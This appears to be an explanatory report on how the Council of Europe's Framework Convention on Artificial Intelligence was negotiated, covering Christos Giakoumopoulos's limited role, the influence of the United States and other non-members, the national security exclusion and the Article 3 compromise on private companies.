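# Christos Giakoumopoulos and the negotiation of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence

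## Who is Christos Giakoumopoulos, and what part did he play in the negotiation?

Christos Giakoumopoulos is a Greek international civil servant who headed the Council of Europe's Directorate General of Human Rights and Rule of Law from August 2017 until 2024. During those years, government delegates negotiated the organisation's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The convention deals with the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and is the first binding international treaty on the subject. Staff from his directorate general prepared the delegates' meetings, wrote papers for them and helped to present the first draft. Giakoumopoulos himself is on record discussing AI in only two speeches, one of which touched on the treaty, and he is not known to have intervened in the talks.

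### How the Council of Europe makes a treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, based in Strasbourg. Its best-known institution is probably the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states under the European Convention on Human Rights. Hanne Juncher, one of the organisation's directors, told a meeting with the African Union that it is "quite distinct from the European Union" (*Dialogue OCDE-Union africaine (UA) sur l'intelligence artificielle (IA)*, 2024). States outside Europe can join its treaties.

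A Council of Europe treaty starts in the Committee of Ministers, which is made up of the members' foreign ministers or their deputies. The ministers set up a committee of government delegates, whose terms of reference give it a task, a deadline and a budget. The delegates elect a Chair and a small steering group, the Bureau, and work through successive drafts. They then send the finished text to the Committee of Ministers for adoption. After that, states can sign the treaty, but they become legally bound by its obligations only if they also ratify it.

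The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) negotiated the Framework Convention. Under the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023), each member state had one vote. The EU, non-member states such as the United States and Japan, and the companies and campaign groups with observer status could send representatives to the meetings but could not vote. The Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, had no vote either.

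### From CAHAI to the CAI

In September 2019, before any negotiation began, the ministers adopted terms of reference for the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI). According to the Council of Europe's *First meeting of the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)*, the committee's job was to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible.

CAHAI first met in Strasbourg that November. The delegates elected Gregor Strojin, a Slovenian, as Chair and put Thomas Schneider of Switzerland on the Bureau. According to the Council of Europe's *Abriged Meeting Report* (2019), they began their study by ordering surveys of the AI work already under way in international organisations, the binding and non-binding rules that already applied to AI, and the risks and opportunities of AI. They left open what kind of legal framework would suit. The Bureau was to do this mapping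 "with the support of the Secretariat", a phrase that describes fairly well how the staff worked for the next four years.

CAHAI produced a paper on the possible elements of a legal framework before its mandate ended. Strojin presented it in Rome in April 2022, at the first plenary of the CAI, the committee that succeeded his. *New Committee on Artificial Intelligence launches negotiations in the Council of Europe* (2022), a notice from ECNL, a civil society group that took part in the meetings, described the plenary as the start of a two-year negotiation. Bjørn Berge, the Council of Europe's Deputy Secretary General, asked for a final text by autumn 2023 in his speech, published by the Council as *Opening of the First Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He said that the ministers still had to decide, in Turin on 20 May, what the work should lead to, and that he hoped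 for a new convention. The ministers later set 30 April 2024 as the deadline for the draft, and the CAI held its last negotiating session that March, close to ECNL's two-year estimate.

The records of the first two plenaries show fairly clearly who did what. In Rome the delegates discussed the Secretariat's outline of the future instrument. According to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022), they unanimously recommended that the instrument be legally binding and open to non-member states, and instructed the Secretariat to pass the recommendation on to the ministers. They elected Schneider as Chair and Strojin as his deputy, and tasked the Chair with preparing a draft before the next meeting.

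Schneider and the Secretariat jointly presented that draft, the "Zero Draft", at the second plenary in Strasbourg in September 2022, as the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022) records. The delegates made a first pass through the preamble and four chapters. They also moved the detailed work into a drafting group of "potential Parties", those who could one day join the treaty. This excluded companies and campaign groups, which cannot join a treaty.

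The staff therefore had their best chance to shape the text in the outline and the Zero Draft. A first draft carries weight because everyone afterwards argues over its wording. But the Chair had the mandate to prepare the Zero Draft, and from September 2022 governments controlled the drafting.

### The career and the office

Giakoumopoulos is a human rights lawyer who had worked for the Council of Europe and its institutions for thirty years before he became Director General on 1 August 2017. None of his job titles there referred to technology. According to the Council of Europe's *Director General Christos Giakoumopoulos*, he was born in 1958 and joined in 1987, with early posts in the legal affairs directorate and the registry of the European Court of Human Rights. From 1994 to 2002 he was deputy executive secretary of the Venice Commission, which advises states on constitutional questions,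 and for the next two years he ran the office of the organisation's first Commissioner for Human Rights, Alvaro Gil Robles. He was then general counsel of the Council of Europe Development Bank in Paris. He returned to human rights work in 2006 as Director of Monitoring and became Director of Human Rights in 2011. From 2014 to 2016 he also advised the Secretary General on Ukraine.

A Director General has very little formal power to decide anything in a treaty negotiation. The Council of Europe describes the directorate general's task as giving "support and advice" to the Committee of Ministers and its committees, which include the CAI as well as committees on crime, biomedicine, counter-terrorism and anti-doping. The description also includes developing legal standards, such as conventions. The Director General can presumably choose who works on a file and influence the advice they give,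 and he has access to the Secretary General, whom his office exists to advise. He cannot vote on an article or adopt a text, and the Secretariat did not decide who could observe the negotiation. In September 2022 the heads of the member states' delegations met behind closed doors to hear two organisations that wanted observer status, Fair Trials and the 5Rights Foundation, and the committee granted it to both.

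The CAI's secretariat sat inside Giakoumopoulos's directorate general. An organisation chart dated 1 February 2024, six weeks before the last negotiating session, shows him at the top (Council of Europe, 2024). Below him are Juncher's Directorate of Security, Integrity and Rule of Law, then a department for Digital Development and Governance under Patrick Penninckx, then a Digital Development unit under Kristian Bartholin, the Secretary of the CAI. By rank, two managers stood between Giakoumopoulos and Bartholin, who ran the committee's daily business.

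He could have given the treaty only part of his time. The same chart shows that he was also responsible for the staff who supervise the execution of the Strasbourg court's judgments, for the secretariats of the anti-corruption and anti-money-laundering bodies, for work on prisons, drugs and wildlife, and for the new register of damage caused by Russia's war in Ukraine. A Council of Europe chart from September 2023 also lists him as acting Executive Secretary for the committee against torture. The CAI was small by comparison. Its terms of reference for 2024 budgeted for one and a half Secretariat posts, although the attendance list for that March has five people under the heading "CAI Secretariat".

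### What he said about AI

The earlier of the two speeches closed an online conference of media ministers on AI, media and democracy, which the Council of Europe and Cyprus organised together and held in June 2021. In *Closing remarks by Christos Giakoumopoulos*, Giakoumopoulos (2021) spoke of a "clear demand" for digital tools and services built around human needs and rights, and praised the ministers for taking it up. He promised that the Council of Europe would keep giving guidance on the use of technologies, including AI, so that the media would adopt them with full respect for freedom of expression. He thought the standards for this should come from the European Convention on Human Rights.

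Most of the speech dealt with disinformation, the finances of the press after Covid-19 and the safety of journalists, which he called alarming. He did not mention an AI treaty, although CAHAI had by then been studying one for a year and a half. This may only be because the audience was there for something else.

The second, more relevant speech is *Intervention de M. Christos Giakoumopoulos* (Giakoumopoulos, 2024), which he gave in Paris on 11 March 2024 to the general assembly of the IERDJ, a French research institute for law and justice. He said that the committee negotiating the Framework Convention was then holding what should be its last meeting.

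Giakoumopoulos argued that it was important to have a legally binding framework on AI with global reach. He called the recommendations already adopted by UNESCO and the OECD key stages, but said that ethical norms and market regulation would not be enough by themselves to protect people from abuse and misuse. He also argued that if countries, or even whole regions, each legislated alone, the protection of fundamental rights could become fragmented.

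He then listed the participants: the 46 member states, the EU, eleven other states including Argentina and Uruguay, and about 70 non-governmental organisations and private-sector representatives. He told the assembly that this breadth would help make the final text solid and balanced. Next, he described a note on generative AI in which another Council of Europe body advised judges to keep control of their decisions and look critically at whatever a tool like ChatGPT proposes.

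It is hard to tell how much of this was personal conviction. He presented the convention as something the heads of state and government had promised, at their Reykjavik summit in May 2023, to finish as a priority. A Director General speaking in public three days before the end of a negotiation was unlikely to depart from that line. He argued in general terms for having a treaty, took no position on any disputed clause, and did not mention the dispute over whether the obligations should cover private companies. Elsewhere in the speech, while comparing legal forms for a possible treaty on human rights and the environment, he said that a stand-alone convention could deal with the responsibility of companies more easily than a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights. Inferring a view on AI companies from that remark would be guesswork.

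AI was a short passage in a long address, between the environment and Ukraine, and this seems typical of his public work. His official page lists his speeches and articles, and the titles from 2017 to 2023 cover subjects including prisons, drug consumption rooms, migrant children, sport, the death penalty and data protection. No title mentions AI or the CAI.

### His absence from the meeting records

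The CAI met in plenary ten times before the treaty was ready. Giakoumopoulos is not among the Secretariat officials on the attendance lists that the Council of Europe (2022) compiled for the first plenary and the Council of Europe (2022) for the second, and his name is also missing from the Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2024) for the tenth and last. Other officials did attend:

| Plenary | Senior officials | CAI Secretariat (without assistants) |
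|---|---|---|
| 1st, Rome, April 2022 | Bjørn Berge, Deputy Secretary General; Jan Kleijssen, director under Giakoumopoulos; Claudia Luciani, director in the directorate general for democracy | Penninckx, Bartholin, Louise Riondel, Vadim Pak |
| 2nd, Strasbourg, September 2022 | Kleijssen; Luciani | Penninckx, Bartholin, Riondel, Pak |
| 10th, Strasbourg, March 2024 | Juncher and Penninckx for Giakoumopoulos's directorate general; Jeroen Schokkenbroek for democracy; Jörg Polakiewicz for legal advice | Bartholin, Riondel, Pak |

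In the early phase, Kleijssen was the directorate general's most visible representative. He and Luciani chaired the first CAHAI meeting in 2019 until the delegates elected Strojin. He gave closing remarks in Rome and opening remarks in Strasbourg. In between, at the Bureau's first meeting in May 2022, he told its members what the ministers had done in Turin, according to the Council of Europe's *Abriged Report* (2022). By September 2023, Juncher headed Kleijssen's directorate. Kleijssen returned for the last plenary as an advisory board member of ALLAI, a civil society organisation with observer status. Schneider, the Chair, sat throughout as a member of the Swiss delegation, so he represented a government and did not answer to the Director General.

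Giakoumopoulos was in Paris on the morning of 11 March 2024, when the final session opened in Strasbourg. The session ran for four days, so he could have joined it later, but his name is not on the list of participants. Three lists out of ten cannot rule out that he attended one of the other meetings. He could also have exerted influence in ways that are ordinary for a senior official but that no list would record, such as telephoning an ambassador, commenting on a draft or speaking to the Secretary General. Still, from CAHAI's first day onward, others consistently took the visible roles. A Deputy Secretary General, who ranks above him, opened the first meeting of each committee, and directors who ranked below him spoke for the staff after that. On this evidence he delegated the work, and no document has surfaced that would justify crediting him with a particular clause or compromise.

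### The handover to Esposito

Giakoumopoulos was almost certainly still Director General when the Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on 17 May 2024. His successor, Gianluca Esposito, had been in post for five weeks when the convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September and the first states signed. The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* gives the dates of adoption and opening for signature. The Council's *Director General Gianluca Esposito* states that Esposito, until then head of the Secretary General's private office, took up the post on 1 August 2024. The organisation's list of office-holders gives only the years 2017 to 2024 for Giakoumopoulos, but it has nobody between the two men.

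Two weeks after Vilnius, the new Director General met the CAI. In his speaking notes, *Exchange with the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (Esposito, 2024), he gave "particular thanks" to the Chair, the Vice-Chair and the Bureau, whose handling of complex negotiations had "ensured the result". The notes do not mention his predecessor. He offered the Secretariat's support and information, within its mandate, to any state that wanted to sign and ratify.

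## How did the United States, Canada, Japan and other non-members shape the treaty?

The governments that took over the drafting in September 2022 included several from outside the Council of Europe. These non-members had no vote in the CAI, but the organisation needed their signatures to give the treaty global reach. The United States used this leverage. Together with Canada and Japan, it pushed for general principles instead of detailed rules, and it proposed the states-only drafting group that the committee adopted. It also wanted a broader treaty on national security than the European Union would accept, but did not get one.

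### Eleven states without a vote

Eleven non-member states took part in the negotiation: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Uruguay, Argentina, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States were already standing observers to the Council of Europe, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. The International Chamber of Commerce, which attended as an observer for business, reported in *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that only these five and Israel were taking part in September 2022. The other five states joined later.

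Non-members had no vote, but they could speak, propose wording and sit in the drafting group. The lack of a vote probably mattered less than it sounds, because the Europeans could have voted through a text but could not have made the United States sign it.

Thomas Schneider, the Chair, told a panel in June 2024 that he wanted these countries on board because most AI systems come from outside the EU or outside Europe altogether, according to the machine-made transcript in EuroDIG's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024). He recalled "hard fights" over whether to write a European convention, built on the European Convention on Human Rights and its court, or one that could attract other countries. People had criticised him in the media for being too inviting to non-Europeans. By January 2024 the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, along with the United Kingdom, were threatening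 not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024).

Several non-members put a lot of staff into the work. For the last plenary, in March 2024, the Council of Europe listed 62 people from ten of them:

| Non-member | Delegates | Where they worked |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 16 | Ministries including internal affairs and communications, foreign affairs, and economy, trade and industry |
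| Canada | 14 | Foreign ministry and UN mission, justice, Treasury Board, industry |
| Israel | 8 | Justice, foreign affairs and innovation ministries, Innovation Authority, digital agency |
| United States | 7 | Justice Department (4), State Department (2), White House science and technology office (1) |
| Uruguay | 5 | Data protection, public information and e-government agencies |
| Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru | 12 together | Mostly foreign ministries, diplomatic missions and an attorney general's office |
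| Holy See | 0 | |

France and Germany sent two people each, although the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU's members, had its own team. Twenty civil society, academic and other private organisations sent 37 people, six of them from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a US-based campaign group. IBM and Telefónica each sent one person. Google, Apple, Meta and Microsoft sent nobody, although Meta and Microsoft had attended in January 2023. The companies had probably lost interest because they saw early on that the treaty would contain little to trouble them.

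The United States and the Commission dominated the talks, even though the American delegation was less than half the size of the Japanese one.

### What the United States wanted, and how far Canada and Japan agreed

That judgement comes from Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), the fullest account of the governments' positions. It rests partly on seven anonymous interviews from July and August 2025, with two members of the CAI's Bureau, another government participant, a Commission official, a campaigner, a company representative and an AI expert. Hoxtell identifies none of the interviewees as American, so some of what follows about US motives may be second-hand.

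US officials wanted the first binding AI treaty to suit American interests. According to Hoxtell, they also hoped that like-minded democracies could agree on what a democratic state should and should not do with AI, which might help them compete with China. But Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and the Biden administration could act only within existing law, for instance by executive order. Its negotiators therefore had no comprehensive national framework and did not want to get ahead of domestic policy. They argued for high-level principles and for obligations that covered only public uses of AI.

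Allison Peters of the State Department gave a more diplomatic version at a panel in December 2024, transcribed in Digital Watch's *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights* (2024). She spoke of a shared baseline among democracies, cooperation between governments once the treaty was running, and room for companies to innovate. Because she was defending a finished deal in public, her remarks are better evidence of how Washington wanted to present the treaty than of what it had sought in the negotiations.

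The delegation also faced opposing pressures at home. On 24 January 2024, during the CAI's ninth plenary, the US industry association SIIA wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken to oppose any binding standards for private industry. Its *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024) warned against giving up regulatory authority to "an unelected European body". Members of Congress, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, wanted the delegation to promote the administration's domestic priorities, such as algorithmic transparency and action against algorithmic discrimination.

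Canada agreed with the United States on flexibility, but its lead negotiator, David Fairchild, gave his own reasons. He told the EuroDIG panel that his job was to keep the convention applicable to as many states as possible. He had often argued during the negotiations that the treaty did not need the support of the EU's AI Act, which did not always please the Commission. He said European law was "not interesting to Canada" when it was signing an international treaty. As Meyer (2024) noted in *The first international treaty on AI governance*, Canada was trying to pass its own AI legislation at the time and held a public consultation to inform its approach.

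Fairchild discussed the negotiation again that December, on the panel at which Peters spoke. In the captions, IGF's *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights* (2024), he says it had "no floor". Most countries had no AI law, so the delegates were setting a minimum standard, whereas treaties usually raise an existing one. He also says the negotiators created a conference of the parties, a regular meeting of the states that join, so that countries that had missed the talks could take part in later discussions of the treaty.

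Japan is the only non-member whose comments appear in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Japan found the draft's scope unclear and too broad, and it listed sixteen paragraphs as too ambitious, including some on risk assessment and all three on prohibited AI practices. The final treaty has no list of prohibited practices and leaves bans and moratoria to national authorities. Japan wanted this change, but other governments also preferred a flexible text, so the change cannot be attributed to Japan alone.

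The three governments therefore agreed on general principles and on keeping companies outside the default obligations. The United Kingdom, which did have a vote, sided with them on both. Public accounts contain very little about what the Latin American states asked for. Australia's ambassador for cyber affairs, Brendan Dowling, told the IGF panel that he liked the treaty because it was not "overly onerous or prescriptive", but also said that governments should not expect companies to be the guardians of rights.

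### Why the Europeans waited, then accepted a looser text

The European Union was writing the AI Act while the CAI was negotiating the treaty, and it did not want the two to conflict. In August 2022 the Commission told EU governments to take no further part in the negotiation, according to a Euractiv report cited in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission needed a mandate from those governments to negotiate for them, and received one on 21 November 2022. The governments reasoned that the convention might affect common EU rules or alter their scope, so the EU should negotiate as a bloc on matters within its exclusive competence.

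Commission officials deliberately slowed the CAI until then, as Hoxtell learned from interviews with the Commission official and the campaigner, and serious negotiation began only in spring 2023. The delay irritated other delegations. In Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023), Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes of CAIDP complained of a further effect, that many governments were now sending officials who handled the AI Act's market rules instead of the human rights experts one would expect.

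The timetable also slipped. In January 2023 the committee still planned to finish that year. By June it had cancelled the September plenary meant to endorse the text and expected to adopt the treaty in March or April 2024, after the planned completion of the AI Act, according to Luca Bertuzzi's Euractiv report *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023).

Once the EU did negotiate, it was less strict than its own AI Act might suggest. Hoxtell names Germany, France, Spain, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Ireland, Hungary and Romania among the governments that, like the Commission, thought wide participation more important than an ambitious text. Their reason was that the AI Act would bind them whatever the treaty contained, so vague wording would do them little harm at home and might bring in countries with no AI law.

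Mario Hernández Ramos, who led Spain's delegation, said at the EuroDIG panel that some delegations had wanted a specific bill of rights for AI. He said they gave it up because other governments wanted national laws first and would have found detailed international rules hard to win support for at home. Fairchild told critics of the result that half a loaf is better than none.

Campaigners thought the Europeans were conceding too much. AlgorithmWatch, Access Now and ECNL wanted enforceable rights, independent oversight and explicit prohibitions, and they warned that the treaty could end up as a declaration of principles. In AlgorithmWatch's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023), observers asked the drafters to use CAHAI's earlier paper on legal elements as their baseline. By early 2024, the negotiators had removed provisions on health and the environment,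 trust in AI, and human oversight, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*. The campaigners did win a requirement in Article 16 that states assess the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and a mention of environmental impact assessments in the Explanatory Report, the official commentary on the treaty.

### The national security exclusion

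The United States wanted the treaty to cover more national security activity than the EU did, the reverse of their usual positions.

The Zero Draft already exempted AI used for national defence. In its 2022 comments, Japan questioned whether anyone could draw a sharp line between intended uses at the design stage, because much AI has both civilian and military applications. It also asked what "national defense" meant, given that "national security" is a broader term.

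The EU's position followed from the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal for that law excluded military uses but did not explicitly exempt national security. EU governments objected because the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to them, and the final Act excludes military, defence and national security purposes. They also gave the Commission no mandate to bring national security into the CAI negotiation, so it could hardly have conceded the point even if the Americans had persuaded it.

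According to Hoxtell, US officials argued that the treaty should cover national security uses of AI. They reasoned that any government could later apply to join, and that this coverage would prevent a country that disrespects human rights, such as China, from joining without accepting limits on its security services' use of AI. They also thought that states which do respect human rights should not exempt themselves on security grounds if they wanted to set a global norm. The argument about China comes from the interview with the campaigner, so it may be a sympathetic outsider's reading of the American position. For the point about norms, Hoxtell also relies on a government participant. Hoxtell mentions no other government siding with the United States on this issue.

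The Americans eventually gave way. Article 3 lets a state exempt activities that protect its national security interests from the convention, on the understanding that it conducts them "in a manner consistent with applicable international law", including human rights law, and with respect for its democratic institutions and processes. Civil society groups had pressed for that qualification, and Hoxtell considers it a victory for them.

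The clause seems to add little beyond a reminder, since a state must respect the human rights law that binds it anyway. States do not have to apply the treaty's own requirements, such as impact assessments and remedies for the people affected, to national security activities. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) similarly criticizes the provision, calling it a "blanket exemption" and noting that, under the Explanatory Report, it applies whatever type of entity carries out the activity. A private contractor working on a security system would presumably fall under it too.

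Campaigners had fought the national security exclusion from the start. Hickok, Rotenberg and Caunes warned in Verfassungsblog that governments introduce facial surveillance in the name of national security and that it then quickly becomes the default. In *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), CINGO, the Council of Europe's own assembly of NGOs, based its argument on the European Convention on Human Rights, which every member state must ratify. The reasons for the exclusion were mostly political. EU governments would not let an international committee set rules in a field that they had just kept out of EU law, and the exclusion made the treaty easier for other states to sign. These reasons explain the outcome, but they do not address the objection that security services use AI in some of the ways most dangerous to rights.

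### Drafting among states only

The United States proposed the states-only drafting group at the second plenary, in September 2022, and Canada and the United Kingdom spoke in favour. According to ICC's *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), delegates never formally approved the proposal, but the minutes presented it as approved. Anonymous sources told Euractiv that the United States had pressured the Secretariat, but their word is the only evidence for this.

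The idea of a closed drafting group came from the United States, but the member states, which had the votes, decided in January 2023 to keep the group closed. AlgorithmWatch, CAIDP, Fair Trials and other observers had written to the Chair asking to join the group or at least observe its work. The Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023) records that four member states supported closer observation, and ICC names Slovenia and Austria among those sympathetic to the observers. The United Kingdom and the EU then proposed keeping the group closed, and the rest agreed. The Commission had at first favoured open drafting, but it gave in when some EU governments sided with the United Kingdom and the United States.

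Hickok, Rotenberg and Caunes called the decision "at odds with the Terms of Reference" of the committee. Hoxtell also concludes that it went against the terms, because they required meaningful participation by civil society. This is arguable, since under the terms in force by 2024 the CAI was to help strengthen "meaningful engagement" with civil society "where relevant", which does not clearly guarantee a seat at every meeting. But the Council of Europe had let civil society help shape its modernised data protection convention, which supports the critics' case.

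Schneider replied that observers had been closely involved in CAHAI's work and would still have a say. A plenary would be held before and after each drafting session, and everyone would receive the new text, with reasons for the changes, within days of the session. Governments defended the closed group by citing speed, candour and leaks that had been complicating the talks. In February 2023 the Chair condemned recent breaches that had made delegations' positions public, and the Secretariat raised the classification of documents from "restricted" to "confidential", according to the Council of Europe's *4th Plenary Meeting* (2023). The Chair argued that delegates must be able to take positions without being quoted in public. The case for candour is reasonable, since few diplomats will propose a compromise if they expect to read about it the next day. But the leaks he condemned seem to have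 come after the decision to close the group, so they cannot fully explain it.

The observers had a weaker position than Schneider's description implies. They had little time to comment on drafts, and confidentiality kept them from consulting their own members. Campaigners often repeated their written comments aloud in the plenary to make sure delegates had noted them.

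## Does the treaty bind private companies?

The Framework Convention does not directly bind companies. It binds the states that join it, and the EU. Each party must apply the treaty's obligations to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. It must also address the risks from other companies' AI, either by holding those companies to the same obligations or by taking other measures. The closed drafting group reached this compromise in March 2024, after a long argument between the United States and the European Commission.

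### How the scope clause changed

The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft* (January 2023) expressly covered companies. Under Article 4, the treaty would have applied to an AI system throughout its life, "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". The definitions of an AI "provider" and an AI "user" included any person or company, and one article covered the obligations of both. Anyone whose rights were affected by an AI decision would also have had a right to human review.

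This draft would have constrained companies less than its breadth suggests. Article 8 dealt with AI in essential areas such as health, housing and employment. It required states to keep the use of AI compatible with domestic and international law, but only "insofar as these require relevant public and private actors to respect human rights". The article would have added little in a country whose law placed few obligations on employers.

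The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2023) dropped the earlier wording about public and private actors. Its Article 4 covered any AI system with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, without mentioning who ran the system. An asterisk marks the article as a proposal that the Chair had drafted with the Secretariat's help and the committee had not yet discussed.

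Readers have interpreted this silence differently. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, treats the July draft as the point at which the negotiators stopped regulating companies directly. Ævarsdóttir (2024), in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, took almost identical wording to include companies. She is an Icelandic politician who followed the talks for the Parliamentary Assembly, the Council of Europe's body of national parliamentarians. Both readings have some merit, because a clause that does not limit who runs the system covers everyone, but once the text no longer mentioned the provider and user, every duty fell on states.

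By December the delegates had finished their second reading and still disagreed. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published that month contained three options:

- **Option A** kept the July approach and drew no line between public and private.
- **Option B** applied the treaty to public authorities and entities acting for them. For other private entities, each state would take "appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention".
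- **Option C** applied the treaty to everyone but set different duties. States would have to ensure that public bodies complied, while for private entities they would "take steps to address progressively" the risks and impacts.

None of these options let a state ignore companies altogether. According to Ævarsdóttir, clauses allowing a state to exempt companies appeared only in the version that delegates received before the last plenary. The drafting group then settled on the present Article 3 and sent it to the plenary with, in her words, "no time for meaningful analysis and debate". Article 3 combines Option B's split between public and private with Option C's duty to address risks. It drops the word "progressively", which makes the duty slightly firmer than in the December text.

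### The case for opt-in and the case for opt-out

The United States presented its opt-in proposal at a plenary in Strasbourg shortly before Bertuzzi's June 2023 Euractiv report, *EU’s AI ambitions at risk*, described it. Under the American text, the treaty would automatically have covered only AI designed, developed or used by a state or someone acting for it. For other AI, a party could "declare the extent to which this Convention shall apply within its jurisdiction".

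There was a good legal argument for letting states opt in to covering private companies, since the American negotiators could promise nothing beyond existing US law. With an opt-in, the United States could have joined without making a promise it might not keep, and any European government could still have covered its own companies. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* noted that the treaty's reach also depended on American, Canadian and Japanese signatures.

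Bertuzzi also reported in *Europe's Push to Regulate AI Accelerates* that the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel backed the American position in 2023. By January 2024, Akin Gump counted Japan among the supporters too. The United Kingdom is a member of the Council of Europe, so the split was not simply between members and non-members.

The Commission wanted the treaty to cover the public and private sectors by default. The National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* reports that it later offered an opt-out from certain obligations for a limited time. The argument for an opt-out is that it covers companies unless their government publicly exempts them, whereas an opt-in lets a government leave them outside the treaty by doing nothing, without having to explain why. Bertuzzi thought the opt-in would spare Washington the embarrassment of a public exemption.

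Critics of the American position wrote to Antony Blinken that if US law was the obstacle, the United States could "take a derogation or exception" for itself without weakening the text for everyone else. Ævarsdóttir preferred Option A but would have accepted an opt-out with strict conditions, because it would have given a minority of states their exemption and kept companies covered everywhere else.

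An opt-out would seem to meet the American legal difficulty about as well as an opt-in, since a state that exempted its companies on joining would not need new legislation for them. The problem was probably the time limit, because once the exemption expired, the United States would have needed laws that Congress might never pass. This is a guess, because the governments' negotiating positions are confidential.

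The Secretariat's role is also hard to establish. Bertuzzi wrote that Euractiv understood it to have "indulged the idea" of an opt-in to secure as many participants as possible. One anonymous source suggested that the Secretariat hoped Washington would pay for outreach on the AI treaty, as it did for the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention. Bertuzzi named no official, so his article is not evidence about Giakoumopoulos, although the committee's secretariat sat in his directorate general. The indulgence also had limits, since the scope article that the Secretariat helped the Chair draft a month later contained no opt-in.

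Jan Kleijssen, who had been a director under Giakoumopoulos, said after the talks that he had "pushed hard for a strong instrument, especially with regard to the private sector". It is unclear from the remark, which Ævarsdóttir quotes, whether he did this as an official or later for the civil society group ALLAI.

### How the final rule works

Under Article 3 of the treaty, which the Council of Europe (2024) adopted in May 2024, a state's obligations depend first on who is running the AI system. If it is a public authority, or a private actor working on its behalf, the state must apply the whole treaty. The Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024) defines "public authority" broadly, from municipalities to supranational bodies, and includes private persons who exercise official powers. The same rule covers companies working under contract with a public authority.

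For all other private activity, the state must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. The Explanatory Report says the state has to adopt measures or keep existing ones, and that acknowledging the risks is not enough. The state does not necessarily have to pass a law, and voluntary measures can count.

When it signs or ratifies the treaty, the state must also declare whether it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors or take "other appropriate measures". Those chapters contain nearly all the treaty's substance, including its principles, remedies and rules on risk assessment. A state can amend its declaration at any time, and Article 3 does not prohibit a move from full application to lighter measures. Within two years of joining, the state must report to the Conference of the Parties on what it has done about both public and private AI.

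Suppose that an employer uses software to rank job applications. The Explanatory Report lists recruitment among the uses of AI that could lead to human rights violations. What the treaty requires depends on who the employer is and what the state has declared:

| Who uses the software | State that applies Chapters II to VI to companies | State that chooses other measures |
|---|---|---|
| A ministry | Full obligations | Full obligations |
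| A recruitment firm selecting staff for the ministry | Full obligations | Full obligations |
| A private employer hiring for itself | Full obligations, through national law | A duty on the state to address the risks by means it chooses |

Where the full obligations apply, the state must have measures to ensure adequate transparency and oversight and to prevent discrimination. It must also have measures to identify and reduce the risks, with testing before first use where appropriate. If the software could significantly affect human rights, a rejected applicant should be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest the decision.

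A state that has chosen other measures might publish guidance for private employers, encourage a voluntary code or rely on its existing discrimination law. The applicant may still be well protected, but the treaty would not oblige the state to make the employer's records available. In either case, the state's other human rights obligations still apply, and Article 3 forbids it to use the choice to avoid them.

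The two choices may differ less in practice than they do in the table. Even under the full obligations, a state can comply through guidance, industry agreements or laws it already has, so two states with opposite declarations could treat the private employer in much the same way. Stoyanova likewise finds the two choices hard to distinguish clearly. She also expects disputes over what "acting on behalf" of the state means. For example, a private hospital that treats public patients may or may not be acting for the state when it uses the software to hire nurses.

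### Is this an opt-in?

Chapters II to VI apply to most companies only if a state decides that they should, which resembles the opt-in that the United States had asked for. Hoxtell expects the exemption of most private-sector activities to limit the treaty's effectiveness.

Article 3 requires every party to address the risks from private companies' AI activities, and to declare and later report how it does so. Under the American proposal of 2023, a state that made no declaration would have had no obligations regarding its private sector. The American and European proposals each had a default, but the final text has none, so each state must choose its approach.

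The strength of the remaining duty depends on what the other parties will accept as an "appropriate" measure. The Conference of the Parties can make recommendations on this, but these are not legally binding. A government that did very little could face little more than awkward questions.

### The objections

In April 2024, the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) unanimously approved an opinion that called the different treatment of companies "a significant loophole". It argued that nobody could predict what the treaty would require of companies from one state to the next. It also cited European Court of Human Rights case law, which requires states to protect people from abuses by private actors as well as by officials.

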